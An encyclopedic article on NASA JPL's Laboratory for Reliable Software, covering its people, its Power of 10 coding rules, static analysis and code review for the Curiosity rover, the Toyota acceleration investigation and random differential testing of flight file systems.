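# The Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory

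## How the laboratory began, who worked there and what it set out to do

The Laboratory for Reliable Software (LaRS) is a research group that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) set up in 2003 to make spacecraft software more dependable. JPL, in Pasadena, California, is a research centre that the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) runs for NASA. It builds and flies many of the agency's robotic missions to other planets. LaRS works mainly on flight software, the programs that run on a spacecraft or rover rather than those that controllers use on the ground. Gerard Holzmann led the group, and its other best-known members are Rajeev Joshi, Alex Groce and Klaus Havelund. Much of their work went into the software for Curiosity, the rover that NASA's Mars Science Laboratory mission landed on Mars in August 2012.

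### Why JPL wanted it

Flight software was growing fast. Holzmann told NASA Tech Briefs in 2009 that Curiosity would carry more code than all earlier missions to Mars combined. He put the figure at a couple of million lines, according to Feinman (2009) in *NASA developer secures way to the stars*. More code means more mistakes unless programmers make fewer per line. A year before the laboratory was founded, Lowry, at NASA's Ames Research Center, had already written in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions* of "recent Mars mission failures attributed to software faults".

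Landing makes the problem worse. When Curiosity came down, a radio signal took 14 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so the rover would have landed or crashed before controllers could learn that the descent had begun. The landing program runs only once, on a one-of-a-kind machine, in conditions that engineers cannot fully reproduce on Earth.

In *Ruling Out Bad Behavior*, an interview for Caltech's engineering magazine *ENGenious*, Holzmann described how a routine update eventually left Mars Global Surveyor without power. The spacecraft had orbited Mars since 1997. The update was written one word off in the computer's memory and corrupted two neighbouring values, but nobody noticed. Six months later, when the solar panels had to move from their winter to their summer position, the first bad value made them turn too far. The spacecraft went into safe mode, treated the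 panels as stuck and rotated its whole body to point them at the Sun. This also exposed the batteries to sunlight. The fault protection software treated the resulting heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging them. The second bad value then prevented the spacecraft from pointing its antenna at Earth. The cycle repeated until the batteries were empty. This happened in 2006, too late to influence the decision to found the laboratory, but it is the kind of failure the laboratory was trying to prevent, in which every part of the fault protection worked as programmed.

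### Four methods

Static analysis searches the text of a program for likely errors without running it, so it can cover code that no test reaches. It is good at finding general mistakes, such as reading a variable before it has a value, and some tools can prove that a particular operation is safe. But it cannot show whether the program does what the mission needs, and many of its warnings are false.

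Random testing runs a program on many randomly chosen operations and inputs. It needs a test oracle, which is some way of deciding whether a result is correct. A failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, but a program that passes every test may still fail on inputs that weren't tried.

Runtime verification checks a single execution of a program, either as it runs or from its log, against a formal specification of correct behaviour. It can show whether that execution followed the specification, but it does not guarantee anything about other executions.

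In model checking, a computer systematically searches through the states a system can reach, looking for one that breaks a stated property. If the search finishes without finding one, it proves the property, but only for the engineers' model of the system. With large programs, the search often cannot finish.

### The founding

Accounts differ a little on who started the laboratory. On 1 May 2003 JPL (2003) announced that Holzmann had joined "to further develop the newly established Laboratory for Reliable Software", which implies that it existed before he arrived. The IEEE Computer Society (2014), announcing an award to him, wrote that he had left Bell Labs "to start" it. His publisher, InformIT, says he came "to help set up" the laboratory, and Holzmann told ENGenious that "we started" it when he joined.

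JPL's announcement deserves the most weight because JPL founded the laboratory and wrote the announcement at the time. Most likely, JPL's management created the group, at least formally, shortly before May 2003, and Holzmann turned it into a working laboratory. None of these accounts mentions a member before him. David Atkinson, the JPL manager in charge of new computing initiatives, called Holzmann "the obvious choice to lead our new initiatives in this area".

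From the start, JPL wanted the group to study methods and tools for every stage of a program's life, from its beginnings through design and testing to monitoring software aboard highly autonomous spacecraft. Holzmann later described the founding more modestly to NASA Tech Briefs, as "more or less" an experiment to see whether the group could help with some of the harder software problems.

### The people and what they brought

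Holzmann came from the Computing Science Research Center at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he had spent 23 years. There he developed SPIN, a model checker for programs whose parts run in parallel, which JPL's engineers were using before he arrived. In the late 1990s he worked on the software for a new telephone switch, and he and his colleagues found a way to convert ordinary program code into models that SPIN could search. Until then, people had usually written such models by hand from the design. Many of his colleagues left Bell Labs around 2001 and 2002, and he told NASA Tech Briefs that about twenty of them went to Google. He chose JPL because of the passion he saw in the people working on space missions.

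The speaker biography for Woodcock, Chapman and Joshi's conference session, *Verified Software Experiments*, describes Joshi's career. He too had worked at Bell Labs, in its mathematics group, before taking a doctorate in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. He then joined the Systems Research Center in Palo Alto, which belonged to the computer maker Compaq, later part of HP. His projects there included Denali, a program that searches for the fastest sequence of machine instructions for a given task, and the theorem prover Verifun. No published biography gives the date of his move to JPL, but he and Holzmann were presenting joint work by April 2004. He was the engineer responsible for the Curiosity rover's data management, file systems and high-level communication behaviour.

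Groce says he worked at the laboratory from April 2005 to June 2009. He had just finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University on explaining and locating errors in programs, and had spent summers as a student at Bell Labs and Ames. At JPL he led the development of automated tests for Curiosity's internal test team and worked on random testing of the file systems that store a mission's images and data. He also helped model and verify the launch sequence and fault protection of Dawn, a probe to the asteroid belt.

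Havelund was the last to join, in 2006, at first through a contractor. According to his JPL staff page, *Klaus Havelund*, he had received his doctorate in Copenhagen in 1994 and worked at Ames from 1997 to 2005. JPL listed him as a principal computer scientist from 2007 and a senior research scientist from 2009. He worked on checking programs with parallel tasks and, increasingly, on runtime verification.

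### Two earlier studies at Ames

Havelund brought experience from two studies that often come up alongside the laboratory's work but are not part of it. Researchers at Ames carried out both before he moved to JPL, and the first took place at least four years before the laboratory existed.

The first concerned Remote Agent, artificial intelligence software that could plan and carry out a spacecraft's activities without step-by-step commands from Earth. Ames and JPL built it, and it flew on Deep Space 1, a technology test probe that NASA launched in October 1998. One of its three parts, the Executive, ran many tasks in parallel. Each task locked whatever it depended on, so that one task could not switch a camera off while another was using it. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues checked part of the Executive with SPIN in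 April and May 1997.

The team reduced about 3,000 lines of the program to a 500-line model, leaving out most of what did not touch the locks. They then used SPIN to check two properties. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if something a task has locked fails unexpectedly, every task that relies on it must stop. SPIN found five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth was a harmless inefficiency. Each search took 20 seconds or less, but building the model had taken twelve person-weeks. All five errors were real errors in the program. However, the team had simplified by judgement, with no proof that the model preserved every error in the original, so finding no errors would have been only weak evidence that the program was correct.

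One of these errors turned up again. A monitoring task checked the locks, then checked a counter for changes made in the meantime. If there were none, it slept until a signal woke it. If a change occurred after the task read the counter but before it went to sleep, the signal came too early and the task missed it. This is a race condition, an error that appears only when parallel tasks run in a particular order. Havelund and his colleagues proposed combining the counter check and going to sleep into a single step that no other task could interrupt.

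On 17 May 1999 Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1. It had met 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when the Executive froze. Two of the Executive's tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same gap between looking and sleeping, in another part of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing at JPL had never triggered the deadlock. The mission team found the cause that day and completed the remaining objectives that Friday.

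The Ames group meanwhile tested whether its tools could have found the error without help from the people who had already debugged it. Over the weekend, half the group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The other half received these lines with no hint of where the error might be, and built a model in the programming language Java. Havelund's translator, Java PathFinder, converted it for the model checker SPIN, which reported the deadlock on Sunday. SPIN's contribution was limited, because members of both halves recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the work to the right place, and SPIN then confirmed what they suspected. Knowing about the error in 1997 had not kept it out of code written later. Havelund and colleagues explain that the faulty part did not exist when they did their first analysis, which was a trial of the technology and never meant to cover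 the whole program. Because an analysis protects only the code it covers, protecting a mission requires running such checks throughout development.

In the second study, *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues compared the methods on the control program of K9, a prototype Mars rover at Ames. They prepared a Java version of about 7,300 lines and a C version of about 4,500, and planted twelve errors taken from the developers' change records. Only ten counted, because one served as a training example and the program could never reach another. Eight people, including Groce, then a student, worked in teams of two. One team used ordinary testing, one static analysis, one model checking, and one what the study calls runtime analysis, which combined runtime verification with a tool that infers from a single execution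 whether a different order of events could have caused a race condition or a deadlock. Each team had 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the program.

Testing did worst on errors between parallel tasks. The testers never found the planted race condition, while the runtime team found it in all three versions. One deadlock was found only by the model-checking team. Model checking did better than testing in every category, which surprised the researchers, but it also produced false alarms, which decreased only as the team got to know the code. The runtime team did best on errors in carrying out the rover's plans, but much of that success came from printing the program's actions and comparing them with the expected ones, which is close to what the testers were doing.

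The static analysis team dropped out of the comparison because it worked on different code and its tool looked for different kinds of error. Long runs of the tool took about eight hours, and at least one took 23. The tool marked many operations as possibly faulty, and the team overlooked some obvious errors among them. Team members also read the code closely and found four mistakes that the tool could not have caught.

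Brat and colleagues rightly warn against generalising from these results. Only one pair of people used each method, so differences in the results may be due to the people rather than the methods. The teams also found 18 errors that nobody had planted, but the researchers left these out of the scores because they could not tell how many were distinct. Even so, the methods missed different errors. The deadlock that only model checking caught was of a type that the runtime tool could not detect at all, which is a reason to use several methods together.

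### A tool for every stage

In 2005 the laboratory began its most ambitious project, Reliable Software Systems Development, with partners at NASA Ames, Princeton University, Bell Labs, the research institute Kestrel and the aerospace company Northrop Grumman. Holzmann told NASA Tech Briefs that people make mistakes at every stage of building software, and that most stages rely on other people reading documents to catch them. The project aimed to give each stage its own tool to make mistakes less likely and catch the rest sooner.

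The group's plan started with requirements, the statements of what a program must do. Engineers tend to keep these in slides and spreadsheets, in a form that computers can't analyse. The group built a tool, RCAT, that records requirements in a form with an exact meaning. SPIN can then check whether they contradict each other or leave gaps, and engineers can later use them to generate test cases. The group planned to use model checking during design, static analysis during coding, and a mixture of random tests, simulation and prototypes during testing. The finished software would also contain safeguards against any remaining errors. The subtitle of *Reliable Software Systems Design* (Holzmann and Joshi, 2008) summarises the programme as "Defect Prevention, Detection, and Containment".

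The project won an award of about $15 million over five years in a NASA competition, but the money stopped after about a year and a half, when NASA reorganised the funding programme. Holzmann, who ran the project, said that results were just starting to come in and that reviewers had rated it among the best in its group. Because the project ended early, nobody saw the complete chain of tools at work on a mission.

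Parts of it went ahead more slowly. By 2009 static analysis was a normal part of software development at JPL, and a coding standard from the laboratory applied to all new flight software. The group had also changed how it worked with missions. Holzmann told Feinman that its members took the unusual step of joining the flight software team for Curiosity.

### Fault containment

The last item in the plan came from Holzmann's view that it was not reasonable to expect error-free software, however good the tools. He told NASA Tech Briefs that an engineer who builds a skyscraper does not rely on every beam being perfect, and that reliability is a property of the whole structure. He wanted flight software that keeps working when one of its parts fails.

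In most flight software of the time, a fault in one module (a part of the program with its own job) usually made the whole computer restart. On a quiet day on the surface of Mars, the mission only loses some time, but a restart during a launch, an entry into orbit or a landing would destroy it. Fault containment means isolating the modules from each other, so that the software can restart or replace a faulty one while the others keep running.

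Engineers have long protected hardware by carrying spares, since two copies of an electronic part will rarely break at the same moment. This method does not transfer directly to software. Copies of a program contain the same errors and will fail in the same way when given the same inputs, so a useful spare has to be a different program.

Curiosity carried a simpler backup of its landing program, called "second chance". The rover had two main computers, which ran at the same time only during the landing. The first ran the full program, while the second stood by with the backup, ready to take over if the first computer failed. Holzmann credits such precautions to JPL's flight software team, which included Joshi and other laboratory members, and does not claim this one for the laboratory. It is also coarser than the containment he had in mind, which would replace a single module rather than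 an entire program. The first computer worked throughout the landing, so the backup never had to take over, and the mission did not show how well it would have worked.

### The members since then, and the laboratory today

Groce left in June 2009 for Oregon State University and moved to Northern Arizona University in January 2017. Havelund has stayed at JPL, according to his 2026 conference profile, *Klaus Havelund*. Joshi was still there in 2017, according to his profile for that year's SPIN conference, *Rajeev Joshi*. By 2021 he was at Amazon Web Services, the affiliation he gives in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3*, which he co-wrote that year.

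Holzmann's later employment is less clear. The IEEE Computer Society described him as head of the laboratory in December 2014. His profile on a conference website, *Gerard Holzmann*, lists JPL as his employer and links to events in 2021 and 2025, but he registered it in 2016 and may not have updated his employer since.

No source shows whether the laboratory still operates in 2026. Havelund's 2026 profile lists JPL as his employer but does not mention the laboratory.

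## Coding rules, static analysis and code review

When Holzmann arrived at JPL, every mission began software development by writing a new coding standard, a list of rules for how its programmers should write code. The new lead usually adapted the previous project's list to suit their own preferences. Holzmann told NASA Tech Briefs that these lists held "hundreds and hundreds of rules" that no developer seemed to read or take seriously, and that tools could not check most of them. The number looks exaggerated. JPL (2009), the common standard that eventually replaced the lists, names three earlier JPL project standards among its sources, and they had 24, 82 and 141 rules. But his complaint about checking applies to short lists too, because nobody can check a couple of million lines of code by hand against even 24 rules.

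Holzmann reviewed software failures from the previous few decades and found that the same few problems recurred on almost every mission. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) sets out ten rules to address them in programs written in C, the language of most JPL code. Each rule had to address a known risk and be checkable by a tool. This excluded rules about where to put brackets, which address no known risk, and instructions to write clearly, which a tool cannot check. He stopped at ten so that programmers could remember them all.

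### Three of the rules in C

One rule requires every loop to have a fixed limit on its repetitions that a static analyser can confirm. The loop below adds up the sizes of the items in a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next.

```c
while (p != NULL) {
    total += p->size;
    p = p->next;
}
```

If an error elsewhere makes the last item point back to an earlier one, this loop never ends. With a limit, it stops and reports the problem:

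```c
for (i = 0; i < MAX_ITEMS && p != NULL; i++) {
    total += p->size;
    p = p->next;
}
if (p != NULL) return ERROR;
```

Some loops should run forever, such as the one that divides the computer's time among tasks. Holzmann reversed the rule for these loops, requiring that a tool be able to prove that they cannot end.

Another rule forbids programs from allocating memory after startup. In C, `malloc` reserves a block of memory and `free` releases it.

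```c
char *image = malloc(size);
if (image == NULL) return ERROR;
if (!read_image(image, size)) return ERROR;
send_image(image, size);
free(image);
```

If `read_image` fails, the function returns before it reaches `free`, and the block stays reserved. Every failed read loses a little more memory. The program may run for months before it has none left, far longer than most tests. Under the rule, the programmer sets the space aside in advance:

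```c
static char image[MAX_IMAGE];
if (size > MAX_IMAGE) return ERROR;
if (!read_image(image, size)) return ERROR;
send_image(image, size);
```

The program then has no memory to give back, so programmers can't forget to return it. The drawback is that the program always holds enough memory for the largest image it might handle. Holzmann also banned recursion, in which a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Every call in progress takes up space in memory called the stack. Without recursion, a tool can calculate the most stack space a program will need. Together, the two bans make it possible to prove that the program will never run out of memory.

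In the third example, Holzmann asked for an average of at least two assertions per function. An assertion is a condition written into a program that must hold whenever execution reaches it.

```c
if (!c_assert(speed >= 0 && speed <= MAX_SPEED)) {
    return ERROR;
}
set_wheel_speed(speed);
```

If another part of the program passes an absurd speed, the function stops and reports an error. Otherwise the bad value would reach the motor or cause trouble somewhere much harder to trace. The rule forbids assertions that a tool can prove will never fail, so programmers can't meet their quota with conditions like `1 == 1`.

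The definition of `c_assert` that JPL later printed in its standard is meant to log the file, line and condition of each failure, but it is missing a pair of parentheses. The result is therefore always false, and every assertion fails even when its condition holds. Another rule in the same document tells programmers to use parentheses to make the order of evaluation explicit. No working flight software can have used the definition in that form.

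The remaining rules limit functions to about 60 lines, confine each variable to the smallest part of the program that needs it, and require programmers to check the values that functions receive and return. They also restrict pointers, which hold memory addresses, and the preprocessor, which rewrites the text of a program before compilation. The tenth rule requires programmers to turn on every compiler warning from the first day, run at least one static analyser daily and eliminate all warnings. Even if a warning is false, the programmer has to rewrite the code that triggered it. Holzmann's reason was that many developers had dismissed a warning as false and found out much later that it was right.

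Almost everyone who wrote to Holzmann about the rules liked them but wanted an exception to one, and each critic picked a different one. Holzmann took this as a sign that he had probably chosen well, but it is weak evidence for the rules because it shows only that no single rule struck many readers as wrong. He told NASA Tech Briefs that every rule has exceptions, and that even a red light does not stop a fire engine going to a fire. But he said a programmer who wants an exception should think hard about it and write down the reason for others to read later. The only evidence Holzmann could offer that the rules prevented failures was "encouraging results" from experimental use at JPL in 2006.

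### One standard for all of JPL

Over the next two years the laboratory expanded the ten rules into a standard for all of JPL, with outside contributors including Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, who wrote the classic textbook on C. The standard's other main source was MISRA C, a set of rules that the motor industry had written for software in cars. Neither source covered programs that run many tasks in parallel, so the standard added rules for them. One forbids programmers to coordinate two tasks by making one wait a fixed time for the other. This method depends on guessing how long the other task will take, and wrong guesses had already caused race conditions that endangered spacecraft.

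The standard has six levels, and each includes all the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Name | New rules | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language compliance | 2 | 2 | No warnings from compiler or analyser |
| 2 | Predictable execution | 10 | 12 | Limits on loops |
| 3 | Defensive coding | 7 | 19 | Assertions |
| 4 | Code clarity | 12 | 31 | Short functions |
| 5 | MISRA C, mandatory rules | 73 | 104 | |
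| 6 | MISRA C, advisory rules | 16 | 120 | |

All code written at JPL must meet level 1. Mission-critical code, including everything that ran on Curiosity, must meet level 4, and the top two levels are for software on which people's lives depend. Nine of the first 31 rules are recommendations, which programmers may choose not to follow if they state a reason. A project needs a written waiver from JPL experts who do not work on it to depart from any of the other 22. JPL expected the first four levels to add no measurable cost to new code, but warned that making older code comply would take more effort with every level.

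Curiosity's team wrote 82 coding rules of its own in 2006, but the mission later became the first large project to enforce the common standard. Its developers had to take a course on the reasons for the rules and pass an exam before they could write or maintain flight software.

The 2009 standard required at least one assertion in every function longer than ten lines. The laboratory later replaced this with a minimum density of 2%, or roughly one assertion in every 50 lines, for the flight software as a whole and for each module. Curiosity's flight software reached 2.26%, well above earlier missions. Programs with more assertions tend to have fewer remaining defects, but this may be because careful programmers write more assertions.

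Earlier missions had switched their assertions off after testing. Curiosity's team left them on in flight and connected them to the fault protection software. By default, a failed assertion puts the spacecraft into a safe state, where engineers can look for the cause before normal work resumes. A badly written assertion can interrupt a healthy spacecraft, so assertions need careful review.

### Four analysers every night

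The laboratory worked with the makers of commercial analysers to automate checks for most of the rules. JPL paid one of them, GrammaTech, to add Power of 10 checks to its tool CodeSonar, and the company included them in the commercial version in 2008, according to NASA Spinoff's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011). Other vendors later added checks too, and SciTools' *The Power of Ten*, part of the documentation for another commercial tool, lists ready-made ones.

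Holzmann told Feinman that in 2009 JPL typically built the software of a large mission once a week, and that the full set of checks took about 18 hours. Curiosity's team later ran four analysers every night: Coverity, CodeSonar, Semmle and Uno. Coverity is fast and filters its warnings heavily. CodeSonar follows longer paths through a program, which takes more time but can find subtler errors. Uno, which Holzmann wrote himself, looks mainly for variables used before they have a value, uses of null pointers, and reads or writes past the end of an array. He admitted that Uno and other free tools were not nearly as good as the commercial ones.

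The team used four analysers because their warnings overlapped surprisingly little. If each one misses most of what the others report, some errors probably escape all four.

### Scrub and the review figures

Experienced programmers reading each other's code can spot design flaws that no analyser would detect. They are less reliable at finding routine slips, and they find far fewer flaws once a session covers more than a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of Curiosity's code. Holzmann therefore wrote a program called Scrub, which *SCRUB* (Holzmann, 2010) describes as a way to combine human review with the output of analysers.

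Reviewers first commented on the code in Scrub, which already displayed the latest tool warnings alongside it. The programmer responsible for the module then had to answer every comment and warning with "agree", "disagree" or "discuss". According to Tech Briefs, each of these two steps took about a week. Finally, everyone involved met once to settle the open items, and they could overrule the programmer. Scrub also let developers compare their module's quality with their colleagues', and Holzmann thought this worked well because nobody wanted to be the worst.

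Between 2008 and 2012 the team held 145 reviews of Curiosity's flight software, covering about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84% of these led to code changes, and the rates for people and tools differed by less than two percentage points. Programmers disagreed with 12.3% of the items and were overruled at the final meeting in a third of those cases. Because most items needed no discussion, the team had time to review critical modules more than once.

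These percentages are slightly inconsistent. The items that programmers agreed to, those on which the meeting overruled them and those that led to a change after discussion total about 89%, not 84%. More importantly, a change does not prove that the original code was wrong. The standard required programmers to remove even false warnings, so some changes must have done only that. The laboratory did not publish how many changes removed an error that could have harmed the mission, or how many serious errors the reviews missed. The figures do show that programmers took the reports seriously, which Holzmann could not say of the old coding standards.

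Scrub remained in use after the Curiosity project. By 2018, other groups at JPL maintained it and many missions had used it, according to Barner (2018), in *CAE-SCRUB for Incorporating Static Analysis into Peer Reviews*. Barner, a JPL engineer, also wrote that Scrub was difficult to install, could produce an overwhelming number of warnings, and did not rank them by severity, so reviewers could not quickly tell dangerous errors from trivial ones. NASA's software catalogue now offers a successor, *OpenSCRUB*.

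### The Toyota investigation

In 2010 the US Department of Transportation asked NASA to find out whether electronics could explain reports of unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) lists Holzmann and his JPL colleague Ed Gamble among the investigators, along with Lowry and others from Ames. Holzmann told ENGenious that he and his colleagues worked full-time at Toyota's offices for about five months, where they had unlimited access to the source code but could not take it away.

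The team concentrated on the 2005 Camry, whose engine software had more than 280,000 lines of code. The team used the laboratory's usual tools, including Coverity, Uno and a version of CodeSonar with checks for JPL's coding rules. It also used SPIN to search for errors in how parallel tasks interact, and built simulations of the throttle control.

NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, the software appendix to the report, states that Toyota's program allocated no memory after start-up, although its coding rules did not explicitly require this. The rules set no limits on loops, and Coverity found 17 that might never end. About 200 functions were longer than 75 lines. Coverity issued 418 warnings, or 1.41 per thousand lines of code, excluding comments, a level that the investigators associated with a well-managed project. CodeSonar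 marked 962 places where the program might write past the end of a block of memory. The team reviewed the warnings and found none that led to unintended acceleration. SPIN found several possible timing problems, but they depended on unrealistic delays, and the team could not connect any to the throttle.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings drivers had reported. It added that "absence of proof" did not vindicate the system, because no reasonable amount of testing could show that such complex software had no errors. Michael Kirsch, who led the study, told Tech Briefs more simply that NASA had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations.

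Two software experts, Michael Barr and Philip Koopman (Bagnara, 2021, *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*), later challenged this picture in an Oklahoma court, where a jury found Toyota liable for a crash. Barr concluded that the 2005 Camry's software contained errors that could cause unintended acceleration. Dunn reports in *Toyota's killer firmware* that Toyota had claimed the program used 41% of its stack, but Barr put the figure at 94%. The program also used recursion, which can increase stack use further, and a stack overflow can overwrite other data. NASA had written that the program protected its throttle variables by keeping several copies, but Barr found that it did not always do this for key data. According to *Toyota's killer firmware*, the car's main processor also lacked the error-correcting memory that Toyota said it had. Koopman (2014) stressed the importance of the throttle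 software, because a driver who pumps the brakes loses the power assistance that helps stop the car.

Barr's evidence undermines NASA's account of the program's safeguards more than it undermines NASA's formal conclusion, which allowed for errors that the team did not find. Barr and Koopman testified for the plaintiffs. A verdict on liability does not establish which fault, if any, opened a particular throttle. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement, because NASA has not released much of the analysis by Holzmann and his colleagues. Neither NASA nor the laboratory appears to have published a reply to Barr.

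## Random testing and the checking of logs

In January 2004, 18 Martian days after landing, JPL's rover Spirit stopped communicating with Earth. For the next few days it made contact only occasionally, and the sessions often broke off. JPL's engineers found that its computer kept restarting, which prevented it from shutting down properly at night and drained its batteries. The cause was the file system for the rover's flash memory, which keeps data without power. At every start, the file system reserved working memory according to the number of files, including deleted ones. Files left over from the landing and 18 days of new data had pushed the amount above what the rover had, and running out of memory triggered the next restart. JPL told the rover to start without its flash memory, recovered what data it could and reformatted the flash memory.

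Groce, Havelund and colleagues point out in *Establishing Flight Software Reliability* that the file system and the rest of the flight software both behaved as described, but that limited testing had left the effects of combining them poorly understood. Each would have passed a test against its own description.

Spirit's failure and some less publicized problems convinced JPL's flight software engineers that commercial flash file systems were not ideal for critical work. The laboratory set out to write one that used a fixed amount of memory and could survive restarts and hardware failures. To test it thoroughly, the group needed a way to tell whether each test's result was correct.

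### A trusted twin

Programs write to flash memory in small units called pages, but they can only erase a whole block of pages at a time, and they generally have to erase a page before writing to it again. The file system therefore has to track outdated pages and clear them away. It also has to cope with blocks wearing out, radiation corrupting data, and the computer restarting halfway through a write.

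A computer can easily generate millions of random file operations, but nobody can work out millions of correct results by hand. The laboratory had no complete formal specification to serve as a test oracle either. It did have other file systems that did much the same job and that people had used heavily for years. Groce, Holzmann and Joshi, in *Randomized Differential Testing as a Prelude to Formal Verification* (2007), describe how they used these for differential testing. They ran the new file system on an ordinary computer with simulated flash memory, usually next to a Linux file system, and repeated these steps:

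1. Sometimes set up a hardware fault in the simulated memory, such as a failed write or a sudden restart.
2. Choose a file operation and its inputs at random, such as creating a directory called `/a`.
3. Apply the operation to the new file system.
4. If a fault occurred, deal with its effects, for example by starting the file system again.
5. Apply the same operation to the Linux file system, unless the fault stopped it from taking place.
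6. Compare the results and error codes, and stop if they differ in a way that matters.
7. Compare the stored files and directories, and check conditions that must always hold, such as that no directory contains itself.

The faults caused most of the difficulty, because the Linux file system never suffered any. For example, the simulated computer might restart while the new file system is creating `/a`. The laboratory required that `/a` then either exist properly or not exist at all, but the test program can't predict which, so it calculates a short fingerprint of the directory structure, file names and file sizes before and after the operation. If the fingerprint has changed, the program creates `/a` on Linux too, so that it can compare the two file systems. If not, it skips the operation on Linux. A long write may legitimately stop partway, so the program writes only as many bytes on Linux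 as the new file system reported writing.

Sometimes the simulated memory reported that it had written a page when it had not. No file system could then return the missing data, so in these tests Groce and colleagues stopped requiring file contents to match. They still required directories to match, because the new file system read directory data back after writing it. The compromise was sensible, but some errors in file contents could go undetected.

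Some mismatches with Linux were false alarms. Linux's error codes sometimes differed from the ones the laboratory wanted, and the POSIX standard, which defines the common file operations, was ambiguous in places. Sorting out these false alarms took most of the first week.

### Choosing useful tests

Most purely random operations are wasted, because a program that makes up file names will keep trying to delete files that do not exist. The laboratory's program therefore kept a list of the paths it had created. If these were `/`, `/a` and `/b`, it might next try one of them again, or add one new part to get `/c` or `/a/b`. It would rarely try `/a/b/c`, because `/a/b` did not exist yet and the operation should fail. It kept deleted paths on the list because file systems often restore deleted files by mistake. It also occasionally chose a completely random path, in case the file system accepted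 an operation it should have refused.

The simulated memory usually had six blocks of four pages, with 200 bytes in each page, or less than 5 kilobytes in total. The flight hardware had 2,048 blocks of 32 pages, with 4 kilobytes in each page, or 256 megabytes. The small size helped because many errors appear only when several limits coincide, for example when the memory is almost full, one block has just failed and the computer restarts. A random test might never reach such a state on the real hardware, but it does so all the time on 24 pages. With even less memory, the file system ran out of space after a handful of operations. The laboratory had to design its software to run at this size, which some commercial systems can't do. It also had to assume that errors on a large memory would generally show up on a small one. This is often true, but nobody had proved it for this file system.

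Test length mattered more than the group expected. With the same total number of operations, changing the maximum length of a test could change the number of failures tenfold or more. Some errors appeared only soon after start-up, so many short tests found them more often than a few long ones. Other errors appeared only after many operations. The best length also changed as the software improved, so the testers had to keep experimenting.

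### What random testing found

In the first week, the tests mostly exposed wrong error codes. From the fourth week, when the group began to simulate failing blocks, most of the errors concerned the file system's list of bad blocks. The file system sometimes wrote to a bad block or failed to use a good one. The group found the most errors in the seventh week, after it tightened its check for the use of bad blocks. The number of errors found each week therefore depended heavily on which errors the tests could detect.

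The tests also exposed more than 100 serious faults in which the file system lost data or stopped working properly. In some cases it lost everything, and in others it lost the contents of a file that the failed operation had not touched. Almost all of these faults required both a specific arrangement of pages and a restart at a specific moment. Groce and colleagues thought JPL's usual tests on flight hardware would have been very unlikely to find any one of them. They expected that many would have reached the delivered software without random testing.

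Between 10 a.m. and 8 p.m. on 22 February 2006, the program produced 610 failing tests with an average of 520 steps, and most of the steps had nothing to do with the failure. The group cut the average to 39 steps with delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing test, runs it again and keeps the shorter version if it still fails. The testers then sorted the shortened tests by apparent cause and gave the developer one from each category, 17 in all, with an average of 30 steps. After each round of repairs, they ran the original tests again in case the sorting had hidden a separate error.

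Shortening a test can also change which error it shows. Some simple errors were so common that they turned up inside tests that had failed for more interesting reasons. The group therefore required the shortened test to fail at the same operation as the original and, if the original ended in an assertion failure, to end in one too.

After 25 weeks the failures stopped. The longest run without a failure eventually passed 3.5 billion operations. Mission use was estimated at no more than 50 million operations a year, so the run was equivalent to 70 years of use, with far more hardware faults than would be expected on a real mission. This is strong evidence against common errors, but as Groce and colleagues wrote, "no amount of randomized testing can establish software correctness".

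In a later case, the testers of the laboratory's simpler storage module for flash memory had limited the random inputs to sizes they considered reasonable. A tool that calculates inputs to force a program down new paths found that certain huge values overflowed when added together and produced a small number, so the module accepted a request that it should have rejected. Running the random tests for longer would not have found this error, because the limits excluded such values.

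The group also used its method on a file system that a contractor had written for a planetary mission. JPL had no access to the source code, but differential testing, which needs only a program's behaviour, still found important problems. The test program turned each failure into a small stand-alone C program so the contractor could reproduce the failure without the laboratory's tools.

### When the tester is wrong

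For Curiosity's file systems, the laboratory switched to running its tests through the model checker SPIN. The tests compare two file systems, and SPIN must be able to return both to earlier states, which is hard to do with Linux. The group therefore compared Curiosity's flash file system with the rover's other file system, which keeps files in working memory. Both had to return exactly the same error codes, so any difference counted as a failure. Because the two might share a mistake, the group also compared the flash file system with a third, independently developed one.

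Over four months, the group discovered several faults in the test program, which had already found important errors. Earlier improvements and adaptations had introduced these faults. The group learned of the problem only because the developers separately found basic errors in the file system that the tests should have caught. Until then, test results had been clean partly because the test program was faulty.

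As a minimal defence, Groce and colleagues suggest counting how many different paths through the code a short test run covers. In ten-minute runs, every faulty version of the tester covered at least 5,000 fewer paths than the standard version. A sudden drop is a useful warning but not proof of a fault, because adding a file-rename operation, a legitimate change, also lowered the total.

### Testing the whole rover

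Curiosity's internal test team of about ten engineers had no trusted equivalent to compare the complete flight software against, so they had to decide for themselves what it should do. In 2008 they brought in members of the laboratory to help automate the work. Groce, Havelund and Smith describe three stages of this effort in *From Scripts to Specifications* (2010).

At first, engineers wrote Python scripts that sent a command to the simulated or real hardware, waited for the expected reports and then sent the next command. The spacecraft sends urgent reports first, so reports often reach the ground out of order. A script could check a counter of failed commands before the latest value arrived and miss a failure. Engineers added long delays to avoid this, and some scripts paused until a person had looked at the screen and pressed Enter.

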